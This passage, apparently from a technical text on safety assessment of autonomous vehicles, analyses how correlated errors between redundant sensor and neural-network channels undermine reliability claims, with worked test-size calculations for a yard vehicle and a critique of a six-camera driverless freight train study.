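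The researchers then sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. If shared difficulty explained all the correlation between the networks' errors, the correlation should have disappeared among images of similar difficulty. It fell to about 0.25 among the images with the most uncertain answers but stayed close to 1 among those with the most confident answers, where if one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Wrong labels might explain some of this, since two correct networks would both appear wrong on a mislabeled image. Uncertainty is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Still, a safety team that relies on errors being independent within each group of encounters should test whether they are.

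Developers can also train networks to make different errors. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty whenever one network gave a wrong answer that the other considered likely. On the letter task, a moderate penalty reduced the correlation between the networks' errors to about 0.5 and raised their pooled accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. The strongest penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. Even if their errors were independent, two networks that were each 72% accurate would both be wrong on about 8% of letters, which is more than the 6.5% pooled error rate of the pair trained without a penalty.

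Different views of the same object worked better. The researchers gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, and the average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.25. Each network alone recognised between 70% and 82% of the digits. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, whereas about 0.1% would be expected if their errors were independent.

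We can't take a correlation for the yard vehicle from these results. The networks were tiny, they classified single objects instead of finding people in a scene, and their error rates were much higher than a safety system could accept. The five views also came from the same data, so they resemble five cameras more than a camera, a radar and a lidar. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to physically different sensors. The experiments are good evidence that changing the network design does little to make errors independent. They are weaker evidence against relying on a different sensor for independence, though even with different views the errors were too closely correlated for calculations that assume independence.

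### Modelling common causes

Reliability engineers have long used the beta-factor model for hardware that can fail from a shared cause, such as a flood that stops two pumps. A share *β* of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest occur independently. For two channels with the same miss rate,

both miss = *βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)²

With *m* at 0.01 and *β* at 0.1, both channels miss the same encounter about 0.0011 of the time, nearly the same as with a correlation of 0.1. Adding a third channel does not reduce the first term, because a common cause disables that channel too.

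The people hidden behind trailers in the foggy yard fit this model well, because no sensor could detect them. They made up 10 of the camera's 100 misses, so *β* was 0.1 for the camera. The radar missed about 200 people in the same 10,000 encounters, so its *β* was 0.05. A single *β* therefore suits identical parts better than different sensors. The model also leaves out causes that make a miss more likely but not certain. For example, the radar missed seven of the 15 motionless, crouching people that the camera missed.

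Such causes are common in driving. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It gives the example of a stationary object in front of a car with radar and lidar. The software for both sensors sometimes has trouble separating still objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss the same object. This casts some doubt on the choice of a lidar for the yard vehicle to find people who crouch without moving, because the software may treat them as part of the background even though the laser reaches them.

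Werling and colleagues model such causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. In the stationary-object example, arrows lead from "the object is stationary" to both "the radar misses it" and "the lidar misses it". Each event's probability depends only on the events with arrows leading to it, and the probability of any combination of events is the product of these probabilities.

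To give this invented numbers, let one object in ten be stationary. The lidar misses 5% of stationary objects and 0.1% of moving ones, and the radar misses 10% and 0.2%. Overall, the lidar misses 0.59% of objects and the radar 1.18%, so independence predicts that both miss 0.00007. The network gives

both miss = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.0005

That is about seven times the figure expected if the sensors' errors were independent, and nearly all the joint misses involve stationary objects. The model that divides the yard's encounters into hard ones and others is a Bayesian network of the same simple kind.

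The makers can use a different source for each part of such a network. They can use yard records to estimate how often fog occurs and staged tests to estimate how often each sensor misses people in it. Werling and colleagues split their failure data by each common cause they identify and estimate a separate miss rate for each part of the data. They use a test track for situations too rare to measure in ordinary driving.

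A network can also include effects beyond the sensors. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. With a loaded trailer on dry ground, the yard vehicle must detect a person from at least 4.6 metres away. If rain reduced its braking deceleration from 4 to 2.5 m/s², that distance would grow to 6.5 metres while the sensors' range shrank.

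Finding the causes to include in the model is difficult. Werling and colleagues begin with a list from specialists and then run planned experiments. In one simulated example, they vary four conditions that might affect how far away a sensor detects a car. They miss the effect of the car's angle in 100 runs that change one condition at a time, but find it in 96 runs that cover every combination, which also show that the effect depends on speed. They recommend keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels, because it can still raise the risk of a joint failure.

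Werling and colleagues begin with three sensors that miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. They assume the sensors' errors are independent because a camera, a lidar and a radar work on different physical principles. Under this assumption, a two-of-three rule has an estimated failure probability of 0.000011. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make it three to six times higher. They accept that using different physical principles often reduces the influence of common causes but can't eliminate it. They also mention the beta-factor model as an alternative, but warn that its parameters are difficult to estimate because failures are so rare.

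Some common causes arise during development. If the vehicle's makers label their radar recordings by looking at the matching camera images, they will leave out people who don't appear in those images. The radar network may then learn to ignore the people the makers bought the radar to detect. A test set labelled the same way would also leave them out, so the test results would not show these misses.

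## Testing whether the combination meets the target

The most direct way to test whether the yard vehicle misses fewer than one person in 1,000 is to put the whole system through many encounters and count its misses. This doesn't require assuming anything about how the channels' errors are related, but the number of encounters needed rises as the target miss rate falls.

### How many encounters without a miss

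If the system misses each person with probability *p*, and encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The makers need enough encounters that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20) ÷ *p*, or about 3 ÷ *p*

If the yard vehicle detects everyone in about 3,000 encounters, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below the target of 0.001. A target of one in ten million would take 30 million encounters. Raising the confidence to 99.99% roughly triples the number of encounters needed for either target.

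With one person an hour in the vehicle's path, 3,000 encounters take 3,000 hours, or about seven months of normal work. Thirty million encounters would take one vehicle 6,000 years. False alarms are much quicker to test, because the vehicle has 1,000 chances an hour to raise one. Thirty hours without a false stop are evidence that the rate is below 0.1 an hour. The makers should spread those hours across different parts of the yard and different weather, since a signpost that causes false stops affects only the vehicles that pass it.

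A shorter test provides little evidence that the system meets the target. A system that misses one person in 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a miss. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua prove a general version of this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, and conclude that such a test cannot reliably distinguish the system from one that never fails.

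A good system can also fail the test. With independent errors, the two-of-three rule misses 0.0008 of encounters, which meets the target, but it has only a 9% chance of detecting all 3,000 people. A system with a miss rate of 0.0001 would pass about three times in four. The makers can improve their chances by planning a longer test that allows some misses:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 0.001 |
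|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A team must choose the row before it starts testing, because extending the test after every miss until the system passes raises the chance of passing a bad system above 5%.

Even a system that properly passes the test can have less than a 95% probability of meeting its target. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures*. Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems tested meet the target and half of those pass, while the other 80 fall just short and 5% of them pass. Ten good systems and four bad ones pass, so nearly 30% of the approved systems are too dangerous.

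They recommend Bayesian methods instead, which start from a stated belief about the error rate and update it with the test results. These methods give a probability that the system meets the target, but they hardly reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) calculate that it takes about 2 billion hours without a fatal accident to show a rate of at most one per billion hours. The formula above gives 3 billion, and the difference comes from the starting belief.

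The formula also assumes that encounters are independent and equally difficult. Berk and colleagues (2017) point out that neither assumption holds for a sensor's successive measurements. Counting encounters instead of images removes much of the problem. But if the same worker crosses the same aisle 500 times in one dry week, those encounters provide far less evidence than 500 independent ones.

For cars on public roads, the test would require an impractical number of labelled images. In their most favourable case, Gottschalk and colleagues start from one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres in Germany and assume one labelled image for every 10 metres driven, which gives 25 billion images. They multiply this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because people will expect machines to be safer than human drivers, and by 2 because perception errors may account for only half of the permitted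 risk. The result is 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about 1.2 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### Testing each channel separately and multiplying

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to avoid this cost by testing each channel to a modest error rate and calculating the rate of the combination. They consider three subsystems and a two-of-three rule. They do not require full independence, only that for any two subsystems,

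P(both err) ≤ *c* × P(one errs) × P(the other errs)

This property is called one-sided *c*-approximate independence. A *c* of 1 allows no more joint errors than would occur if the errors were independent, and a *c* of 5 allows up to five times as many.

The rest of the derivation is short. The combination misses a dangerous situation only if at least two subsystems miss it. Three subsystems form three pairs, so if each subsystem's miss rate is at most *p*, the probability that some pair misses is at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to false alarms, so

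P(the combination errs) ≤ 6*cp*²

For a target of one dangerous error in a billion hours, and with *c* equal to 1, each subsystem may err about once in 77,000 hours. The zero-failure test then takes about 230,000 hours per subsystem instead of 3 billion. The testing time grows only with the square root of *c*, so if *c* were 10, each subsystem would need about 730,000 hours.

Weast applies the same reasoning to a camera channel and a channel that combines radar and lidar. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, he multiplies the two rates to get one joint failure in 100 million hours, ten times better than his goal. He estimates that 100 test vehicles could demonstrate the 10,000 hours in a few months, which is plausible, since each would have to drive about 300 hours without a failure. He overstates the distance needed to demonstrate his goal directly, because 10 million hours at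 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles, not 30 billion. Multiplying the rates counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, which is cautious if failures last only seconds.

Whether the combination meets the target then depends on *c*, which neither paper measures. Weast assumes that channels that can each drive the car alone also fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that bad weather affects cameras and metal objects affect radar. They accept that fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but expect different errors, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting objects that aren't there. This is only partly convincing, because lidar can also miss real people in fog.

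The foggy yard had 19 joint misses instead of two, so *c* was about 9.5 there. If *c* stayed the same as the channels improved, most of the saving would remain, but *c* may change.

### What a small correlation does to the saving

For two channels with the same low miss rate *p* and error correlation *ρ*, the factor *c* is approximately 1 + *ρ*/*p*, so it grows as the channels improve unless *ρ* falls with *p*. If each channel makes one error in 77,000 hours, a correlation of only 0.01 makes *c* about 775, and the limit on the combination's error rate is then about 775 times the target.

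Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much extra testing this correlation would require. If two subsystems were independent and either could detect the danger alone, testing them separately would reduce the number of images needed from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01, each subsystem may err at most 100 times as often as the whole system, so separate testing can reduce the number of images by at most a factor of 100.

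The table shows their method applied to a system with two channels, either of which can stop the vehicle, and a target of one miss in ten million encounters. Each channel has its own test data and is tested at 97.5% confidence, so that both results hold together with 95% confidence.

| | Permitted miss rate of each channel | Total encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test the combination directly | – | 30 million |
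| Test separately, independent errors | 0.0003 | 23,000 |
| Test separately, correlation 0.01 | 0.00001 | 740,000 |

With these allowances, the saving at a correlation of 0.01 is about 40-fold. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a third channel could raise the maximum saving to about 1,000-fold if its errors were also only weakly correlated with the joint errors of the first two. Their calculation applies when any one channel can trigger the response, which also means that false alarms can come from three channels instead of one.

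A team must also prove that the correlation is low. To get nearly the full saving, it must be no larger than the miss rate permitted for each channel, which is the square root of the system's target, *p*<sub>tol</sub>. For independent errors, the correlation calculated from *N* encounters typically differs from zero by about 1/√*N*. The required number is therefore

*N* ≈ *z*² ÷ *p*<sub>tol</sub>

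where *z*² sets the confidence level and is between about 2.7 and 13.8 in their examples. For one miss in ten million, this takes at least 27 million encounters, nearly as many as the direct test.

The two numbers are close because, once we know each channel's miss rate, the correlation depends only on how often both channels miss. Showing that the correlation is low enough is therefore the same as showing that joint misses are rare enough, and estimating the rate of a rare event takes a lot of data.

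Separate testing is still useful for other purposes. Makers can use it to reject a bad channel before they pay for a long test of the combination. It also gives a weak guarantee without assuming independence, because two channels can't both miss the same person more often than the better one misses people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that developers can test perception on recordings. After a software update, developers can therefore replay old encounters through the changed channel instead of driving them again.

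The makers can also keep the calculation but allow for correlation from the start. Berk and colleagues (2018) set requirements for individual sensors using the beta-binomial model, which includes the correlation between sensors' errors. If the yard vehicle had three equal channels with independent errors, a two-of-three rule would meet the target as long as each channel missed no more than 1.8% of people. With a correlation of 0.1, that limit falls to about 0.37% under the model. The makers would still have to show that the actual correlation was no higher than 0.1.

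Berk and colleagues concluded in 2017 that testing redundant sensors is feasible if their errors are only weakly dependent. That seems right, but for a target of one in ten million, much of the evidence for weak dependence has to come from physics and knowledge of the design. The yard vehicle's target is modest enough that its makers can test the combination directly.

### A test for the yard vehicle

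The makers should record every channel during the same encounters. They also need a reference that shows when a person was there. It must be independent of the vehicle's own sensors, because otherwise it would omit anyone they all missed. Radio tags in workers' vests would work, as would cameras on lamp posts if someone checks the footage.

For each encounter, the testers record which channels reported the person in time, whether the software matched the reports, and whether the vehicle stopped. Under the two-of-three rule, a system miss is any encounter without two matched reports before the deadline. This includes misses caused by late reports or failed matches.

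They then need an upper confidence bound on the miss rate, because the observed rate can easily fall below the true rate by chance. Once the vehicle in the foggy yard slowed down near trailer ends, the camera and radar both missed in nine of 10,000 encounters, which seemed to meet the target narrowly. But the 95% upper bound on the expected number of misses is 15.7, so the true rate could be as high as 0.0016. If the true rate is 0.0009, showing that it is below the target of 0.001 would take about 250,000 encounters. Improving the system until it has a comfortable margin is usually cheaper.

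The makers should also divide the encounters by condition and test extra ones in hard conditions, where most joint misses occur. If 5% of encounters are hard, a random sample of 9,000 contains only about 450 hard ones. The makers can stage more, for example by sending a dummy across the vehicle's path on foggy mornings. To get a miss rate for the whole yard, they weight each group's miss rate by the group's share of encounters in normal work, not its share of the test.

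Suppose the makers have improved the detectors and get these results. Each bound has 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with 95%.

| Encounters | Share in normal work | Tested | Missed | Upper bound on miss rate | Bound × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.0088 | 0.00044 |
| Other | 95% | 8,000 | 0 | 0.00046 | 0.00044 |
| All | 100% | 9,000 | 3 | – | 0.00088 |

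The total is below 0.001, so the vehicle passes. It would fail if more than about 6.5% of encounters were hard, so the makers need a good estimate of that share, and operators of a yard with more fog could not rely on the same result. A single miss rate for the whole test would not have shown that the result depends on the share of hard encounters.

Including more hard encounters in the test can make the estimate much more precise. With the miss rates used earlier for a camera and radar that share hard cases, dividing the tests evenly between hard and ordinary encounters gives the same precision as a random sample five times as large. Testers still need thousands of ordinary encounters, because these make up 95% of the total and even a very low miss rate among them takes up part of the miss rate the target allows.

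The staged encounters also have to resemble the real ones. If the makers test only in thin fog, they will underestimate the miss rate in a yard that often has thick fog. They should define the hard conditions before they see the results, because afterward they may be tempted to excuse a miss by reclassifying its conditions as outside the operating domain.

### Why an independence test can mislead

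A team may instead use a chi-squared test, which compares the number of joint errors with the number expected if errors were independent. A large difference is good evidence of dependence, and Gottschalk and colleagues used this to reject independence between their neural networks. A small difference is much harder to interpret, because it can also result from having too little data.

Suppose the makers record 1,000 encounters. The camera misses 10 people, the radar misses 20, and both miss the same person once. If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.2. The correlation between the two sensors' misses is about 0.057. The chi-squared statistic is the number of encounters times the square of the correlation, or about 3.3. This is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the dependence is not statistically significant.

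However, the observed joint miss rate is already 0.001, five times the rate for independent errors and exactly at the target. The 95% upper bound is 0.0047. The data are therefore compatible with independence, but also with more than 20 times as many joint misses as independence predicts. (The test is also unreliable with so few expected joint misses. By a common rule of thumb, it needs at least five, which here would take 25,000 encounters.)

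The test assumes independence until the data disprove it, so a team with little data is more likely to get the answer it wants. In a safety argument, the makers should instead assume that joint misses are too common until the upper bound on their rate is low enough. The same caution applies to the independence test in the rail study described in the next section.

### Estimating errors without a reference

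Finding out what was in front of the sensors is often the most expensive part of a field test. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) examine whether this step is necessary. They use Bayesian inference to estimate each sensor's reliability from the reports of several redundant sensors, without a reference.

The simplest case has two channels and no false alarms. If the radar finds 9,800 people and the camera also finds 9,702 of them, the camera seems to detect 99% of people. This estimate doesn't require knowing the total number of people, but it assumes that the people the radar finds are no easier or harder for the camera to detect than the people the radar misses.

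False alarms add unknowns, so two channels are no longer enough to determine them all. Three channels give eight combinations of "yes" and "no", whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: each channel's miss rate and false alarm rate, and how often a person is present. If the channels' errors are independent both when a person is present and when nobody is there, the frequencies usually determine all seven unknowns.

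The method can run on data from a whole fleet, which would be too much to label by hand. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* notes that the original method was tested on simulated data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) proposes a way to apply such a model to field tests.

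But a person whom every channel misses leaves no trace in the data. Someone with only the sensor recordings from the foggy yard would see:

| Camera | Radar | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Detects | 9,719 |
| Detects | Misses | 181 |
| Misses | Detects | 81 |
| Misses | Misses | Unknown |

If the errors were independent, the number of joint misses would be 181 × 81 ÷ 9,719, or about 1.5. The true number is 19. The estimated miss rates for the separate channels look reasonable, at 0.8% for the camera (true rate 1%) and 1.8% for the radar (true rate 2%). But the estimate of joint misses, which matters most for safety, is too low by a factor of almost 13.

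A more complicated model could include a correlation, but the data from these two channels would then determine the answer only with another assumption. In 2018, Berk and colleagues listed the dependence between different types of sensor as a problem that nobody had fully solved. Disagreements are an easy way to find individual errors and to notice that one channel is getting worse. To find joint misses, the makers still need tags, lamp-post cameras or staged encounters in which they know where the person is.

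### Testing with faults added on purpose

Some causes of joint errors are too rare or too damaging to wait for. Testers can introduce them artificially by altering the sensor data or interfering with the sensors.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines cameras and lidar. They simulated 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault, each in 100 traffic scenarios. They ran every scenario with and without the fault so that they counted only problems the fault caused. A search program then adjusted each fault's settings to make it as harmful as possible. They counted a scenario only if more than five of the versions tried caused a violation.

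The table gives the average number of scenarios in 100 that ended in a violation.

| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of alignment | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor moved out of position | 0.6 | 91 |
| Strong light | 28 | 66 |
| Rain on the sensor (for the lidar, also snow or dirt) | 10 | 86 |

The worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused violations in 34 scenarios, while even the mildest lidar fault caused them in 51. The lidar compensated for many camera faults, but the camera could rarely compensate for lidar faults. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies directly on lidar measurements to locate and avoid obstacles and uses the camera mostly to help identify them. A system with two kinds of sensor can therefore still depend on one of them for a critical task.

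They also tested faults with a common cause, such as headlights dazzling the camera and lidar together, and found that strong light on both sensors greatly increased the number of violations. Rain on both sensors caused violations in about 39 scenarios, fewer than the 86 for rain, snow or dirt on the lidar alone. The two faults probably had different settings, so the figures for combined faults need some care.

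The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of people and cars. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, turned the lidar by hand and shone a bright torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of the selected violations recurred with the covered lens, 82% with the turned lidar and 92% with the torch.

These percentages come from a search for the worst settings, and nobody counted how often such faults occur in traffic, so they do not give the probability of an accident on the road. "Violation" covers collisions, blocking another road user and failing to reach the destination, so a car that noticed its broken lidar and stopped safely could still count as a failure. For the yard vehicle, the makers should count missed people separately from unnecessary stops.

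The toolkit released with *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* could help with this. It includes 41 camera faults, 27 lidar faults and 26 radar faults, each at four levels of severity. It can add a fault to a limited run of images and label every affected one, so testers can check how soon a monitor detects the fault. The review shows what the altered data look like but does not measure how often detectors then miss objects. The makers would have to replay their own recordings through the vehicle's software to measure that.

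They can then combine the result with an estimate of how often each fault occurs. Suppose the thermal camera stops reporting people 1% of the time and nobody notices, so that the two-of-three rule then misses 3% of people instead of 0.08%. Averaged over all encounters, the miss rate is

0.99 × 0.0008 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0011

which is above the target, even though this calculation still assumes that the channels' errors are independent. A test that used only working sensors would not have included these misses.

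## A full calculation for driverless freight trains

A freight train with nobody on board has to detect people, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings when it runs on an ordinary open railway. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates whether cameras alone could do this safely enough. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that a design with six camera channels would miss an obstacle about once in 3 billion hours. That result depends almost entirely on the channels' errors being independent.

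Their target is at most one missed obstacle in 10 million hours, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. This is the rate for safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of the four levels in railway standards. They justify this target by arguing that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) extends the study and adds that the argument may not hold for trains carrying dangerous goods, which would keep a driver on board.

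In the example, the train meets an obstacle or gets degraded images twice a day. If both count as encounters, the train is allowed to miss 1.2 in a million, which is about 800 times stricter than the yard vehicle's target. Showing directly that it meets this target would take 30 million hours without a miss, or 34 years for 100 trains running day and night. The researchers therefore have to calculate the miss rate from its parts.

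### One module with two channels

Each module has two channels with separate cameras. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing without machine learning. Software called a voter combines their outputs. It reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and signals a fault if the channels disagree for long.

Gleirscher and colleagues call this arrangement "2oo2" because the voter accepts that the track is clear only if both channels agree. Under the alarm rules used for the yard vehicle, it would be called one-of-two.

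The next step is to find each channel's miss rate. The researchers propose grouping obstacle images that the network treats alike into classes, then drawing random images from a large database until every class has come up. Working out how many draws this takes is a case of the coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. With 100 equally common classes, the average is about 520 draws.

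Further draws can reveal a class of obstacle that the network never detects. If such a class made up one in 1,000 of the images, 3,000 draws would have a 95% chance of including it. But no number of draws will reveal a class that is missing from the database.

The study has no such measurements for a real train. It assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and notes that published error rates for both kinds of software were no lower than 2%. Peleska and colleagues tried their method of finding classes on handwritten digits, because no public database of railway obstacle images existed at the time.

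The researchers then model the module as a series of steps in which each channel senses, interprets and sends its data before the voter decides. Each step has some probability of going wrong. A program calculates how often the module ends up reporting a clear track, with no fault signal, when an obstacle is there. Sensor and voter faults hardly affect the answer, so the module's miss rate is roughly the product of the two channels' rates:

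0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

With two encounters in 24 hours, one module misses an obstacle at a rate of

(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour

The study gives this value as 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is less than half the correct value and close to the value for one encounter a day. Peleska and colleagues give the correct value. The error does not affect the final result, which the researchers calculate from 0.0016.

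### Three modules

The complete system has three modules and a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it:

hazard rate = (2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016<sup>3</sup> = 3.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour

| System | Misses per encounter | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
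| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Target | 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> |

Three modules beat the target by a factor of about 290, so the 4% figure does not need to be accurate. Each channel could miss 10% of obstacles and the system would still meet the target, as long as the errors were independent.

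### The evidence for independence

The case for treating hardware failures as independent is good. The two channels in a module have their own cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, with no link between them. A blown fuse in one should not affect the other.

Bad weather can affect every camera at once, which the researchers accept they can't avoid. They argue that a camera can itself detect the problem, because dense fog produces a run of identical images without shapes, and snow or a sandstorm produces random noise. They expect at least one of the two channels to detect it and trigger an emergency stop, so they leave bad weather out of their assessment of independence.

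This argument works for weather that ruins the whole image, but a train's detector must pick out obstacles a long way ahead. At 120 km/h, the highest speed the study covers, a freight train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² (an assumed figure) takes about 1.1 kilometres to stop. In mist with a visibility of 2 kilometres, the earlier formula for contrast in fog gives an obstacle at that distance 12% of its clear-air contrast. The track 50 metres ahead keeps about 90%. The image is therefore full of sharp shapes and would pass a check for blank images, even though the obstacle is hard to detect in all six channels.

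Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the remaining errors. The testers run the same images through both channels, use an existing method to find the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and check with a chi-squared test whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If the sets are not independent, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. If they are, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent too, and multiply the miss rates. They report no results from the test.

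The conclusion does not follow, because the channels can use different pixels and still miss the same obstacles. Suppose the network recognises a person on the track by the head and shoulders, and the conventional software by the legs, which interrupt the line of a rail. Mist or dusk fades both sets of pixels together. If 40 of 1,000 test images showed obstacles too faint for either channel, and the channels used unrelated pixels in the other 960, the test might well show no dependence. The module would still miss 4% of obstacles, 25 times the calculated rate.

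The test could also reject a good pair of channels. Two channels that work properly should both rely on the part of the image that shows the obstacle, so the pixels they rely on will tend to overlap even if the channels never miss the same obstacle.

It would be simpler to count the obstacles that both channels miss. If the module's miss rate is 0.0016, 5,000 independent encounters should produce about eight joint misses, enough to notice if the true rate is several times higher. Counting works for a single module because 0.0016 is not very small.

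It doesn't work for all three modules together, which is where the study offers the least evidence. The study treats the modules as independent because their developers would train them differently and use different recognition software. But experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues and by Knight and Leveson showed that neither separate training images nor separate programmers guarantee independent errors.

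### How many shared misses the target allows

The pixel test checks the assumption that the two channels in each module make errors independently, which matters much less than the assumption that the three modules are independent of one another. If the modules were independent, the system would meet its target even with an error correlation of 0.23 between the two channels in each module.

Now suppose that a share *s* of each module's misses are obstacles that all three modules miss, as in the beta-factor model. These shared misses soon outweigh the independent ones, so

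hazard rate ≈ (2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016 × *s*

This reaches 10<sup>−7</sup> when *s* is 0.00075, or about 1 in 1,300.

| Module misses shared by all three | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 3.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 290 times better |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 7 times better |
| 1 in 1,300 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 13 times worse |
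| 1 in 10 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 130 times worse |

To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1 in 1,300, a team would need about 4,000 misses by one module, none of them shared by the other two. At 0.0016 misses per encounter, that takes 2.5 million encounters, as many as the team would need to test the whole system directly.

A share of one in ten is quite possible for six cameras looking at the same scene. Suppose that 1% of obstacles appear through mist, and that each channel misses half of these, independently of the others. All six channels then miss the same 1.6% of the obstacles in mist, or 0.00016 of all obstacles. This comes to 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, 130 times the target, although each channel may miss only 4% of obstacles overall.

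Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or lidar to reduce the hazard rate further. In the mist example, one of these sensors would be needed just to get close to the limit. If a radar had enough range and missed 2% of obstacles in any weather, independently of the cameras, it would reduce the rate to about 2.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. That is still over the limit, but a seventh camera channel that also missed half the obstacles in mist would only halve the rate.

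### The cost in false stops

The study analyses misses only, but under its rule a false alarm in any one of the six channels stops the train.

If each channel had the same false alarm rate as the yard vehicle's camera, 0.001 per decision window with 1,000 windows an hour, the train would make about six unnecessary emergency stops an hour. If the operator accepted one false stop in 1,000 hours, each channel could raise a false alarm in only one window in 6 million.

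This may be especially hard for the conventional channel. *RailVQA* (2026), a paper on computer vision for automatic trains, notes that early methods of finding track obstacles often had high false alarm rates in noisy surroundings. These methods compared successive images or measured apparent movement in them. Developers could reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more than 4% of obstacles.

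Peleska and colleagues treat false alarms as a problem of availability, not safety. However, *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals.

As a remedy, Peleska and colleagues suggest braking only when two of the three modules report an obstacle. With the same invented false alarm rate and independent errors, false stops would fall from six an hour to about one in 83 hours. However, the train would then miss an obstacle whenever two modules did, at a rate of 6.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. To meet the target, each channel would have to miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles, and the researchers accept that the channels would have to improve first. This rule also makes shared errors more dangerous, because the train would miss an obstacle if any two modules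 missed it together.

### What the railway standard accepts

Gleirscher and colleagues caution that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling, accepts redundancy as a way to make a system fail safely only against random hardware faults, such as a component that burns out. It does not accept redundancy as protection against design faults, software faults or the errors of an imperfectly trained network.

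The researchers consider the first two negligible if developers build the hardware and software to the strictest integrity level. They can't treat a network's errors as negligible, and those errors are the main reason for having six channels. They conclude that nobody could certify the system under current railway standards alone, and turn to a newer standard for autonomous products, ANSI/UL 4600.

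The researchers still borrow one rule from EN 50129. Because each module's failure rate is below 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour, they conclude that the system does not have to detect a triple fault, in which all three modules fail together. But they also say that the standard's argument for redundancy applies to hardware. A triple fault caused by mist is much more likely than three components burning out at once.

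Peleska and colleagues also point out that adding modules does not make the final voter safer. They assume that the voter's developers work to the strictest level, and leave a redundant voter for later.

### Obstacle detection for trains in 2025 and 2026

Driverless trains have run since the 1970s, mainly on closed systems such as metros, where platform doors and restricted access allow operators to assume the track is clear. Obstacle detection is less developed for trains on open lines than for cars, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025). Trains need much longer detection ranges, and road datasets contain few fallen trees or rocks.

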